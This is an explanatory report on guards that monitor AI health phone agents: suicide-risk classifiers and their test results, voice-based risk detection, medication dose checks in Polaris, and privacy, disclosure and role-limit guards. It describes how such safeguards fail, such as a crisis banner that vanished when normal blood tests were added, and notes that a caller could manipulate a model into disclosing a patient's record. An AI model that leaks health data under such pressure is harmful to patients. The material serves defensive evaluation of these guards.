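Clinical experts helped write about 300 scenarios. Each specified a patient's background, way of talking and path through the conversation, such as gradual escalation, lasting ambiguity or recovery. One language model, GLM-4.6, played the patient. Another played the therapist without access to the scenario, so it had to rely on what the patient disclosed.

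GLM-4.6 then acted as the judge, labelling every patient message in each conversation five times, and the majority label was used. The judge could read the whole conversation, including what the patient said later, whereas a guard on a live call has only the conversation so far. This should give better labels for ambiguous remarks, since a later message may clarify an earlier one. However, it may also train the guard to flag messages that no clinician would have found worrying at the time.

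The result was 5,812 messages, of which 62.1% were labelled safe, 21.3% self-harm and 16.5% harm to others. Many of the safe messages were deliberately difficult to classify, with metaphors about death or accounts of past trauma. Farinhas and colleagues used the messages to continue training Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier.

### How well MindGuard detects risk

For the test, ten licensed psychologists played seven types of patient in typed conversations with a therapy chatbot. Each conversation lasted 25 minutes and had at least ten patient messages. Three other psychologists labelled every patient message without first seeing the chatbot's answer. The final set has 1,134 patient turns from 67 conversations. The labellers marked 1,092 turns as safe, 20 as self-harm and 22 as harm to others.

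The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the guard gives a randomly chosen unsafe turn a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A hospital also needs to know how many safe turns the guard flags when its threshold is low enough to catch most of the unsafe ones. The table compares MindGuard with two general safeguards, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The last three columns show each guard's results at its default setting.

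| Guard (parameters) | AUROC | Safe turns flagged at 90% sensitivity | Safe turns flagged at 95% sensitivity | Self-harm caught (of 20) | Harm to others caught (of 22) | Safe turns flagged (of 1,092) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard (8 billion) | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% | 15 | 22 | 32 |
| MindGuard (4 billion) | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% | 14 | 22 | 40 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% | 7 | 14 | 11 |
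| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion) | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% | 14 | 12 | 14 |

MindGuard leads on all the overall measures, and specialised training clearly helped. It started from Qwen3Guard, whose eight-billion-parameter version flagged 15.0% of safe turns at 90% sensitivity, even in strict mode. After training, the model flagged 3.1%.

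At the default settings, the larger MindGuard is no better at recognising suicide risk than the best general safeguard, the largest gpt-oss-safeguard. Each caught 15 of the 20 self-harm turns, and they wrongly labelled 13 and 12 safe turns as self-harm, respectively. MindGuard's overall lead in catching unsafe turns comes entirely from harm to others, where it caught all 22 turns and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 15. The AUROC figures don't show this because they combine the two kinds of danger. MindGuard is still far smaller, and a guard with 120 billion parameters would probably be too slow for a phone call.

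The figures at 90% sensitivity have the same problem. At that threshold, a guard catches 38 of the 42 unsafe turns and misses four. All of the larger MindGuard's misses at its default setting are self-harm turns, so it would still miss about four of the 20 self-harm turns at this threshold. Its sensitivity for suicide risk would then be about 80%.

Two comparisons also unfairly favour MindGuard. Farinhas and colleagues report up to 26 times fewer false alarms than general safeguards, but that figure comes from the comparison with the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which flagged only 14 safe turns at its default setting. Its false alarms multiply at lower thresholds, probably because its probability scores barely separate the dangerous turns it missed from safe ones. In the second comparison, the instructions for Llama Guard listed hopelessness, withdrawal and loss of interest as signs of self-harm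 risk. These are close to the symptoms of depression that MindGuard's definition treats as safe.

### What 20 dangerous turns can show

Twenty self-harm turns are too few to establish that any guard is reliable. If a guard misses a share p of such turns, its chance of catching 20 independent ones in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

Even a guard that caught all 20 self-harm turns could have a true miss rate of up to about 14% (one-sided 95% bound). MindGuard caught 15 of 20, which gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 53% to 89%. The uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because the 42 unsafe turns come from only 17 conversations, and turns within a conversation resemble one another. A guard would have to catch about 300 self-harm turns without a miss to bring the bound on its miss rate below 1%. At this test set's rate, psychologists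 would need to label roughly 17,000 turns to find that many.

The labels themselves are uncertain. The three psychologists agreed unanimously on 94.4% of turns, which sounds reassuring until one considers how many turns were obviously safe. Krippendorff's α corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the psychologists reached 0.57, which Farinhas and colleagues attribute to the small number of unsafe turns. But the psychologists also disagreed on about 64 turns, more than the 42 that were finally labelled unsafe. If experts disagree this often, some of a guard's errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous remark.

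The conversations were also typed, by psychologists who know how a crisis usually unfolds. A patient on a call about her heart medicines has no reason to raise suicide, and if she does, it may be in half a sentence between two blood-pressure readings. Her words reach the guard only through speech recognition, which can garble them. The detection rate on such calls could therefore be higher or lower than 15 of 20.

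### MindGuard beside a conversational model

Farinhas and colleagues also tested whether the guard changes what a chatbot does. A language model played patients who began with everyday worries and disclosed a crisis at a planned point. The researchers ran each of 145 scenarios five times, for a total of 725 conversations. When the guard flagged a message, the chatbot received a hidden instruction to respond to the danger.

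Without a guard, the chatbot GLM-4.6 carried on as normal after the disclosure in 25.1% of conversations. The smaller MindGuard cut this to 7.6%, a 70% reduction, compared with 44% for the best general safeguard. Replies that could encourage or enable harm fell from 13.7% to 3.3%. Two other chatbots showed the same pattern.

This is fairly good evidence that a guard's signal can improve the reply, but the effect sizes are less certain. GLM-4.6 generated and labelled MindGuard's training conversations, and it also judged the results here. If GLM-4.6 consistently misses something, MindGuard may have learned to miss it too, and GLM-4.6 would miss it again when scoring the test. Farinhas and colleagues call the exercise an illustration. They have released the models and test data, so others can repeat it with an independent judge.

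### Reading the conversation after it ends

A guard that runs after the conversation ends has an easier task, because it can read everything the patient said. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes such a guard for Sona, a mental health chatbot that people can use by voice or text. After each conversation, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 reads the complete transcript and alerts a clinician if it finds suicidal thoughts, self-harm or imminent harm to others. It also receives summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but these can't trigger an alert without evidence in the current one. MindGuard has no memory of earlier conversations.

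On a separate set of written dialogues labelled by clinicians, the classifier caught all 58 with active suicidal ideation and correctly cleared 307 of 309 harmless ones. Those are the best figures of any guard discussed here, though by the same calculation as before, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. The harmless group also excluded any dialogue with even a warning-level signal, so the test left out the ambiguous cases between the two groups. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that general chatbots make systematic errors at such intermediate levels of risk.

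In actual use by 650 adults over 30 days, the classifier raised 50 alerts. Clinicians looked for missed cases in the conversations of people who had triggered an alert or reported suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire, and found none. They didn't search the other users' conversations, and Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how many disclosures the classifier missed.

The questionnaire raised 234 alerts in the same period. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the questionnaire covers milder thoughts than the classifier does. But part of the gap exists because people answer direct questions on the questionnaire, while a guard can only detect what they volunteer. On a phone call, a well-timed question from the agent might reveal more than a better classifier would.

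### An alert that depended on blood tests

An alert can also respond to the wrong part of a message. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health chatbot in January 2026 (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). In the main experiment, they asked the chatbot how urgently the patient in each of 60 written cases should seek care, and collected 960 responses. In a smaller analysis of 224 responses, they looked at when the chatbot displayed a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline.

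One case was a 27-year-old man who had had suicidal thoughts for weeks, had a method in mind and was asking for help. The researchers made 16 versions of the case by varying details such as his race and whether a friend had played down his symptoms, and the banner appeared in all of them. When they added normal blood test results, it appeared in none. The chatbot's written advice was equally urgent with and without the results, telling him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so the safeguard failed even though the model's answer reflected the problem.

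Across seven suicide scenarios, each with and without test results, the banner appeared in only 4 of 14 cases. It appeared in one of the six cases where the patient had active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind and, by subtraction, in three of the other eight. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this an inversion of clinical risk. These numbers are too small to show that explicit plans generally suppress the alert, since a different result in one or two cases would erase the difference, but the contrast between 16 of 16 and 0 of 16 is much harder to dismiss.

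The researchers tested one version of one product over three days and don't know how the banner works internally. One possible explanation is that routine medical detail diluted the signal. If so, the problem could be worse on a call after discharge, where a remark about suicide would sit among doses, weights and blood pressures. A developer can easily test for this by adding harmless clinical details to a conversation that the guard flags and checking whether the guard still flags it.

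### What tone of voice adds

A transcript leaves out cues that a nurse would hear, such as a flat voice, a long pause or a catch in the throat. Researchers have tried to measure these cues with acoustic features, which describe the sound of speech instead of the words. These features include pitch, loudness and jitter, the tiny irregularities between one vibration of the vocal cords and the next.

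The test closest to a real phone call comes from Su, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Acoustic Features for Identifying Suicide Risk in Crisis Hotline Callers*. They began with 525 suicide-related calls to a hotline in northwest China and kept the 164 in which the caller's level of risk was clear. Callers counted as low risk if they had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and as high risk if they were preparing to carry out a plan within 72 hours or had recently attempted suicide. They cut 273 clips from passages in which callers talked about suicide and trained models to sort the clips by risk level, using sound alone.

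With basic acoustic features, the best model was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. With 50 features selected from a much larger set, accuracy rose to 75%, and the model identified 76% of high-risk clips. That second figure is consistent with 16 of 21 high-risk clips in the test set, so a single clip would shift it by almost five points. High-risk clips came more often from teenagers (43% against 26%) and from males (47% against 34%), so the model may have partly learned to detect age and sex.

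This model could not do a guard's job on a medical call. Every caller had already talked about suicide, and people had found the relevant passages by hand. At most, a similar model might help judge urgency after a text guard has flagged a remark.

*A Smartphone-Based Acoustic Machine Learning Pipeline for Detecting Suicidal Ideation* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of 96 university students, 48 with suicidal thoughts and 48 without, reading 16 set sentences into their phones. The model with the highest AUROC (0.813) missed 13 of the students with suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 10 of the others. The possibility of detecting what people conceal is part of the appeal of voice analysis, but this study can't show whether that works because it excluded students who scored high on a concealment scale.

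Combining sound with words seems more promising than sound alone. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning-Based Case–Control Study on Suicide Risk Identification*, reached 77.8% accuracy using acoustic features and word frequencies from 90 psychiatric patients' answers to emotionally negative questions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Spontaneous Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (2025) uses a language model to extract signs of risk from the transcript and combines them with acoustic features. Neither result shows how many more dangerous calls a guard that already reads the transcript would catch in routine medical calls if it could also hear the voice.

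Reviews of this research can sound more optimistic than the individual studies. *Acoustic and Machine Learning Methods for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025) finds "substantial promise" and cites an AUROC as high as 0.985. It also reports sensitivity of up to 86% and specificity of up to 70%. At 70% specificity, a guard would flag three in ten callers who are not at risk.

Old age, a bad phone line and breathlessness from heart failure all change how a voice sounds, and a model trained on students or hotline callers could mistake any of these changes for distress. Missing real distress because the caller sounds calm is more dangerous. Both Amigo's guard and Sona's instructions treat sudden calm after distress as a warning sign, so a guard should never dismiss worrying words because the caller sounds calm.

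## How does a guard extract medicines and check doses?

A guard can judge a dose more easily than a hint of despair because it has something to compare the dose with. If the prescription is for one tablet a day and the patient takes two, a pharmacist would agree with the guard that the patient is taking too much. Most of the difficulty is in the earlier step of turning what the patient says into a number.

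### From a remark to a verdict

Mukherjee and colleagues' 2024 paper on Polaris describes a patient who says they have been taking 800 mg of ibuprofen six times a day. The table shows the same six steps applied to that remark and to the digoxin remark from the invented call. The woman's digoxin prescription is for 125 micrograms (mcg) once a day, as in a similar example in the paper.

| Step | What it needs | Ibuprofen | Digoxin |
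|---|---|---|---|
| Find the mention | Language model | "ibuprofen" | "digoxin" |
| Match it to a known drug | Lookup, plus a language model if the name is unclear | An over-the-counter drug | A drug on her prescription list |
| Extract the details | Language model | 800 mg, six times a day | One tablet, sometimes a second |
| Find the standard | Lookup | At most 3,200 mg a day | One 125 mcg tablet a day |
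| Work out the dose | Arithmetic | 800 × 6 = 4,800 mg a day | 2 × 125 = 250 mcg on some days |
| Compare | Arithmetic | 4,800 is more than 3,200: HIGH | 250 is more than 125: HIGH |

Once the guard has the details, ordinary program code can do the rest:

daily dose = strength × units per dose × doses per day

If the doses differ, the code adds them up. *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025), which covers written prescriptions, gives the example of one tablet in the morning and half at night, for a total of 1.5 tablets.

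The details need strict definitions. *BRIDGE* (2025), a set of tests of language models on clinical text, has a medication task that defines dosage as the amount taken each time and frequency as how often the patient takes the medicine. A program that confuses the amount per dose with the amount per day can double or halve a dose. Both sources also require an explicit marker for a missing detail. Without one, a program that has no frequency might assume that the patient takes 800 mg of ibuprofen once a day, which would look harmless.

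Sometimes a missing detail doesn't matter. Another patient in the Polaris paper reports taking 100 mg of doxylamine, an antihistamine, without saying how often. The daily limit in the example is 75 mg, so a single dose exceeds it.

Units and tablet strengths also cause errors. A record may list digoxin as 0.125 mg while the patient reads "125" off a box of 125 mcg tablets. The doses are identical, but code that ignores the units would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If the pharmacy has given her 250 mcg tablets by mistake, one tablet is twice her prescribed dose, and a guard that takes the strength from her record won't detect the error.

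"Sometimes" is also hard to convert into a number. If the woman takes a second tablet two days a week, she gets double the dose on those days, and her average is (5 × 125 + 2 × 250) / 7, or about 161 mcg a day, which is 29% too much. The verdict is HIGH either way, but a nurse deciding how quickly to act would want to know how often she takes both tablets.

A correct daily total can also hide a dosing error. One patient in the Polaris paper was prescribed 40 mg of Lasix, a diuretic, twice a day, but took 80 mg in the morning, thinking that this was the dose for the whole day. If the patient then skipped the evening dose, the total would match the prescription, so a guard has to check each dose as well as the total.

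A dose check needs the right limit as well as correct arithmetic. In the US, the usual maximum for prescription ibuprofen is 3,200 mg a day, but the over-the-counter label sets a limit of 1,200 mg unless a doctor advises otherwise. Someone who takes 400 mg six times a day gets 2,400 mg, which is within the prescription limit but twice the over-the-counter one.

### The medication specialist in Polaris

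The medication specialist has two language models. The first, the Medication Detector, runs passively on every turn and returns a structured list of the medicines mentioned, with the context of each. Its training data included brand names, generic names, common misspellings and phonetic variants, because drug names often reach it garbled. The developers also had to keep it from becoming so sensitive that it detected medicines no one had mentioned.

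The second model, the Dosage Evaluator, compares the reported dose with the patient's record or a reference table and returns CORRECT, HIGH or LOW. It looks for errors in timing, strength, frequency and quantity. Nurses created the training conversations by playing patients who made typical mistakes, such as misunderstanding the instructions or taking tablets at irregular times. The developers then replaced words with synonyms, changed numbers and removed details at random, so the model would learn to handle the incomplete way people talk about their tablets.

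This design leaves the comparison, and any arithmetic behind it, to a language model, which is a strange choice because the same paper describes general language models as weak at mathematical reasoning. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) probably helps, but a line of code would multiply 800 by 6 correctly every time. The three verdicts also have no equivalent of "not enough information". For over-the-counter drugs, the specialist prompts the agent to ask for missing details. Otherwise, the developers want the evaluator to infer what the patient meant, although asking the patient would be safer with digoxin.

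Physician-approved tables supply facts that the models may not reliably remember. The tables list maximum doses and the over-the-counter drugs that patients with a particular condition should avoid, and a healthcare provider can add its own forbidden drugs. The check for forbidden drugs ignores the amount, so it rules out even a single 200 mg tablet of ibuprofen for a patient with stage 3B chronic kidney disease, although that is within every dose limit. If a drug is listed as recommended for the patient's condition, the agent tells the patient that it is fine to take, so a mistake in the table could produce false reassurance as well as a false warning.

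HIGH doesn't indicate how dangerous the excess is. In the ibuprofen example, the medication specialist calls the escalation guard, and the agent offers to connect the patient to a nurse. In the paper's digoxin example, the patient isn't always sure whether she has taken her tablet and might take another to be safe. The specialist instructs the conversational model to teach her the correct dose. The agent does this and asks how many tablets she takes each day, but it doesn't ask about nausea, confusion or disturbed vision, which can be signs of digoxin poisoning. It also doesn't mention a nurse, although the paper describes involving the care team when a patient doesn't follow a prescription.

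### Identifying an unfamiliar name

When the Polaris specialist can't match a name, the agent asks the patient to clarify or spell it. If the drug is missing from both the record and the tables, the agent recommends talking to a healthcare professional.

In the 2026 version, Mukherjee and colleagues describe a more targeted method. The agent asks about the most likely source of confusion, such as the name or the dose, instead of asking the patient to repeat everything. It does this when speech recognition confidence is low, when a drug or dose is implausible, or when the answer doesn't fit the conversation.

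The newer speech recognition also receives a list of the patient's known medicines, which should help it transcribe them correctly but may also bias it towards names on the list. Suppose the record contains hydralazine, a blood-pressure drug, and the patient has just started hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. If the system transcribes "hydroxyzine" as "hydralazine", the transcript will match the record and nothing will prompt the guard to ask about it.

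Clarification works only if the system notices a problem. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic's experience with an AI scribe, software that drafts notes from a consultation. The scribe wrote the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care", and turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. A detector would find no drug name in either phrase, so the system would not ask for clarification. Swapping one drug for another is just as hard to spot, because a transcript can contain this error and still be 95% correct, as Behling (2026) points out in *MedWER*. As a partial remedy, the agent can go through the prescription list and ask about every drug the patient hasn't mentioned.

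### The component tests of 2024

The 2024 paper compares the specialist with GPT-4 (June 2023 version), Meta's LLaMA-2 70B and human nurses. In the first three tests below, the researchers added one patient remark to a fixed piece of conversation, and nurses graded the system's single reply. In the fourth, nurses playing patients used mispronounced or vague drug names, and other nurses judged whether the system eventually identified the right drug. The figures are percentages of cases handled correctly.

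| Task | LLaMA-2 70B | GPT-4 | Polaris | Nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a dose against the prescription | 72% | 97% | 94% | 92% |
| Recognise an over-the-counter drug forbidden for the patient's condition | 31% | 56% | 89% | 46% |
| Recognise an excessive over-the-counter dose | 9% | 38% | 82% | 58% |
| Identify a misnamed drug | 68% | 91% | 96% | – |

All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 did slightly better than Polaris at checking prescriptions. The paper doesn't report the number of cases alongside the percentages, but with 100 cases per system, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance. Still, a general model given the prescription did about as well as the specialist model.

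Polaris has a large lead on over-the-counter drugs, but it also had the physician-approved tables. Mukherjee and colleagues state that GPT-4 received all the necessary information in a separate test on hospital policies, but do not say so for the medicines tests. The nurses' low scores also suggest that much of the difference came from access to the facts, since few people remember the maximum dose of every product in a pharmacy. If so, the tests mostly show the value of looking things up, which another model could do with the same tables. Even with the tables, Polaris got 18% of the excessive doses wrong.

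The paper illustrates its marking with the example of a patient with high blood pressure who mentions taking Advil (ibuprofen) for headaches. Polaris advises against it because of the blood pressure, while GPT-4 asks how much the patient takes and how often. GPT-4 might have given the warning on the next turn, but the test ended after one reply.

Another patient, with heart failure and high blood pressure, had started taking Zyrtec-D, an allergy drug that can raise blood pressure. Polaris recommended avoiding it, while GPT-4 called it generally safe and suggested closer monitoring. Both answers counted as correct, although according to the paper such a patient generally shouldn't take the drug. The two systems differed most clearly on the 100 mg of doxylamine. Polaris arranged a transfer to a nurse, whereas GPT-4 suggested mentioning the drug to a doctor and moved on to blood sugar.

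The company later used full conversations. Mukherjee writes in *Polaris 2.0* that a language model played the patient and made remarks such as "after dinner I took n Advils", where n is a number. Nurses marked the replies. When a patient counts in Advils, the guard also has to look up how much ibuprofen one tablet contains.

Hippocratic AI's product page *Polaris 5.0* reports "drug safety" scores of 99.95% for the newest version and 87.19% for the previous one. The company had reported a medication error rate of 0.01% on live calls for that previous version. The page doesn't explain how the company measured drug safety, but the two results for the same version suggest that scores depend heavily on the choice of cases.

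### How well models extract the details

Independent researchers have tested extraction in similar tasks, though not on live patient calls. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten clinical pharmacists acted out medication histories while camera glasses recorded them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned 100 recordings, covering 372 medicines, into structured notes, once with video and once with sound alone.

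| Field | Correct with sound alone | Correct with video |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine name | 297 of 372 (80%) | 363 of 372 (98%) |
| Strength and form | 105 of 372 (28%) | 362 of 372 (97%) |
| Dosing directions | 339 of 372 (91%) | 369 of 372 (99%) |

The 28% is less bad than it looks for a guard that can only listen, because many of the missing strengths were visible on the packs but never spoken, and the researchers had refined their instructions to the model on video, not on sound. The study reports accuracy, but its counts allow rough estimates of precision and sensitivity. Of all 2,160 items, including patient details, the model got 1,750 right with sound alone, left out 358 and got 52 wrong. Sensitivity was therefore about 81% (1,750 of 2,160) and precision about 97% (1,750 of 1,802). Both are approximate, because a field that the model rightly left empty also counts as correct.

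During a call, the agent can repair an omission by asking the patient to fetch the box and read out the strength. Wrong entries are harder to repair because the agent has no reason to ask about them. Even with video, the model sometimes recorded 145 mg tablets as 160 mg.

Patients' own descriptions are a harder test than pharmacists' scripts. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) tested language models on patients' written posts. It reports F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity R as 2PR / (P + R), where 1 is a perfect score. The best F1 for medicine names was 0.969, while scores for dosage ranged from 0.523 to 0.751. A guard may therefore recognise "digoxin" reliably but still get the dose wrong.

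*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to extract doctors' orders from transcripts of consultations. The test set had 100 conversations containing 255 orders, which covered laboratory tests, imaging and follow-up visits as well as medicines. The winning entry, which used GPT-4 and detailed instructions, scored an F1 of 81.8 out of 100 for finding the orders and 66.8 for describing them.

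The description score counts matching words, which makes it a poor measure of dose safety. "Lasix 80 milligrams a day" shares four of its five words with "Lasix 40 milligrams a day", so it would score 80% despite doubling the dose.

The smallest model in the competition, with about three billion parameters, scored only 31.2 for finding orders, which matters because guards often have to be small to be fast. One team also found that a single prompt was more accurate than a chain of four steps, possibly because each step added noise. Splitting the job into detection and evaluation, as Polaris does, could therefore introduce errors as well as prevent them.

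### When the comparison misleads

The Polaris evaluator treats the patient's record as correct. Pharmacists and nurses are more cautious when they reconcile medicines, which means comparing different lists of what a patient takes. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation* divides this work into compiling the best possible medication history, finding discrepancies and resolving them. A guard can help with the first two during a call, but resolving a discrepancy often requires a clinician because either list may be wrong.

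Medication records do become outdated. *Evaluating the quality, feasibility and patient satisfaction of medication history taking*, a pilot study, tested telephone interviews with patients before planned hospital admissions. Many updates to their medication lists involved drugs they had recently started or whose use had changed. The affected drugs included diuretics and beta-blockers, both commonly prescribed for heart failure.

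Suppose the woman's cardiologist doubled her diuretic dose on Monday, but her record still shows the old dose on Thursday. The guard returns HIGH and causes harm, because the agent then persuades her to go back to the lower dose. The agent should first ask whether anyone has changed her dose and, if so, leave the discrepancy to a nurse.

Even an accurate record may be hard to convert into a numerical dose, because prescribers often write instructions as free text. In *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task*, GPT-4 correctly calculated the average daily dose for 94% of hydroxychloroquine prescriptions and 95% of prednisone prescriptions when given 100 examples. Many of its errors were on ambiguous instructions that human annotators also disagreed about. Some instructions contain no daily dose. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures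 in heart failure* kept these in its test set so that programs also had to identify when there was no dose to extract.

"As needed" drugs often have no fixed daily dose. A prescription for one or two 500 mg tablets of acetaminophen every six hours as needed allows anything from 0 to 4,000 mg a day. LOW is then meaningless, and the guard has to check the maximum and the time between doses. In one error that Menz and colleagues found, the model changed "when required" to "one or two tablets at night". A guard that checked against that entry would record a missed dose for a patient who had needed no tablets.

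Acetaminophen is also an ingredient in many cold remedies, so the guard has to add up each ingredient across products. Six 500 mg tablets and four 650 mg doses of a cold remedy total 5,600 mg in a day, although neither product exceeds 4,000 mg on its own.

When a patient says "I stopped that one," the guard has to work out which drug she means, and then whether a doctor told her to stop. If a doctor did, her record is out of date. If she stopped on her own, the dose is LOW, perhaps dangerously so.

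Language models can detect well from written records when a patient has stopped a drug. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, precision was 93% for diabetes drugs and 98% for statins, based on 100 cases of each. Spoken answers are likely to be harder. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) tested how much a model could extract from different styles of clinical text. Sensitivity was 40% for passages with a negation and 49% for those without. It was 58% for terse, note-like passages but 24% for those with the most small words such as "the" and "of", which are common in speech.

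Speech recognition may also drop the negation before the guard starts. *WER is Unaware* (2025), a study of speech recognition in conversations with patients, includes an example in which "not painful" becomes "painful". If "I'm not taking it" loses its "not" in the same way, a guard will record that the patient is taking her tablets.

The tables have no dose limit for drugs newer than they are, so Polaris recommends talking to a healthcare professional instead of inventing a limit. But Mukherjee and colleagues criticise GPT-4 for giving a similar answer about doxylamine, and even a patient who reports an overdose of a new drug could get this response from Polaris. Until someone updates the tables, a nurse or pharmacist has to check the dose, so the system should pass the question to one of them instead of relying on the patient to call.

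## How do compliance guards enforce privacy, disclosure and the limits of the agent's role?

A compliance guard checks the call against legal and hospital rules, such as limits on whose health data the agent may discuss and the requirement to tell the patient that it is a machine. Code can check some of these rules exactly. Others depend on what a sentence implies, and the difficulty is much the same as for a suicide guard.

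### Checking who is on the phone

When the agent phones the woman with heart failure, her husband may answer. One way to protect her privacy is to put her record in the conversational model's prompt and instruct the model not to discuss it until she has identified herself. Mukherjee and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that a caller could still manipulate the model into disclosing some of it. Polaris instead treats the identity check as a gate:

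1. The conversational model asks to speak to the patient. Its prompt contains no health data, and neither her date of birth nor her medical record number.
2. When she comes to the phone, the model asks for her full name and one of those two identifiers.
3. The model forwards her answers to a second component, which checks them against a protected database.
4. If they don't match, the component reports only that the check failed, and the model asks again. After a few failures, it ends the call.
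5. If they match, the system loads her health record into the prompt and the main conversation begins.

An instruction protects the data only if the model follows it every time, even when the caller is upset or claims to be the patient's doctor. The gate works even if the model fails to follow instructions, because the model can't reveal data it doesn't have. It also can't correct a caller who gets the date of birth slightly wrong. The drawback is small, since a misheard birthday usually leads only to a repeated question.

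The identity check protects privacy only if the system withholds everything sensitive until the check is complete. The paper's sample heart-failure script names the condition in its first line, before the check, so the system has to withhold the script as well as the patient's record.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested identity checks with the same kind of fixed snippets they used for medicines. In every case, the caller gave a wrong name, a wrong date of birth or both. Polaris passed 100% of the cases, GPT-4 96% and LLaMA-2 70B 40%, but they again didn't state how many cases they used. Because no caller gave the right details, the test doesn't show how often Polaris would turn away the right patient.

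Even a perfect match shows only that the caller knows the identifiers. A stranger who knows the patient's name and year of birth would have less than a 1% chance of guessing her birthday in three tries, since there are 365 possible dates, but her husband would need only one try. A single check at the start of the call also can't detect whether the patient hands the phone to her daughter halfway through.

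Under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, health plans and most healthcare providers must verify the identity and authority of a person who requests health information before disclosing it, unless they already know both. The rule extends to companies that handle health data for them. It doesn't prescribe particular identifiers. It also lets a provider share relevant information with a relative involved in the patient's care, for example if the patient agrees. Code can check whether a date of birth matches, but it can't check whether the patient has really agreed to let her daughter listen.

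### What the agent has to announce

Disclosures are the easiest duties to automate because the law specifies when the agent must make them. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. On a phone call, the agent must say at both the start and the end that AI generated the communication. It must also give the patient clear instructions for reaching a person. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed, but nobody can review a live conversation in advance.

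AB 3030 doesn't cover purely administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. This exemption is hard to use on a phone call, because a patient who calls to move an appointment may mention chest pain after it is too late to make the opening announcement. The simplest solution is to make the announcement on every call. The patient may also hang up before the closing announcement. An agent could reduce that risk by making it before the goodbyes.

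Federal rules add duties for outgoing calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so whoever places such a call generally needs the recipient's prior consent. The call must also begin by identifying the responsible organisation, and it must give a phone number. Healthcare providers can call mobile phones without consent for some purposes, including follow-up after discharge, but the call must be free to the recipient and generally last no more than a minute. A 20-minute conversation about heart failure is too long for this exemption, so the system should check for consent before it dials.

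The duty to say who is calling conflicts slightly with the identity gate, because the agent has to name the organisation before it has confirmed who is listening. If a cancer centre calls a patient and her husband answers, he may learn from the centre's name something she hasn't told him.

A developer can meet most of these duties with a fixed announcement that the system always plays, instead of relying on the conversational model to say it. The guard then has to confirm that the patient didn't cut the announcement short.

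### What counts as medical advice

Role limits are harder to enforce. Common limits forbid the agent from diagnosing, giving individual treatment advice or claiming to be a clinician. Mukherjee and colleagues describe Polaris as non-diagnostic, which rules out only diagnosis. In one of their examples, Polaris recommends two salads from a restaurant chain, with specific portions, to a patient with kidney disease and high blood pressure.

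That would break a stricter limit proposed by Google researchers. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines individualised medical advice as either a specific diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a medicine, test, referral or lifestyle change. Under this definition, even "avoid ibuprofen because of your blood pressure" is advice, so a guard that enforced the limit would block much of what the Polaris medication specialist is designed to say.

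California law supports the ban on posing as a clinician. AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from using terms in its advertising or functions that indicate or imply that its care or advice comes from a licensed human. A rule-based check can catch "I'm a registered nurse" but would probably miss "when I worked on the cardiac ward", which implies the same thing.

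Since August 2025, Illinois's HB 1806 has prohibited anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but not to make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. A call about heart medicines isn't therapy, but it comes closer if the patient says there is not much point going on and the agent spends ten minutes exploring why. The law also forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states, which could be a problem for a suicide guard in a therapy practice.

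### A guard that removes advice

Vedadi and colleagues built g-AMIE around their definition. It is a guarded version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for diagnostic conversations in text. g-AMIE interviews the patient but leaves the diagnosis and treatment plan to a physician, who later reads its notes and edits or approves a message to the patient.

The conversational model first collects the patient's history. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to narrow it down. Finally, it summarises what it has heard and invites corrections. In the second phase, the model needs the diagnoses in its prompt to choose its next question, so the system can't withhold them as the identity gate withholds health records.

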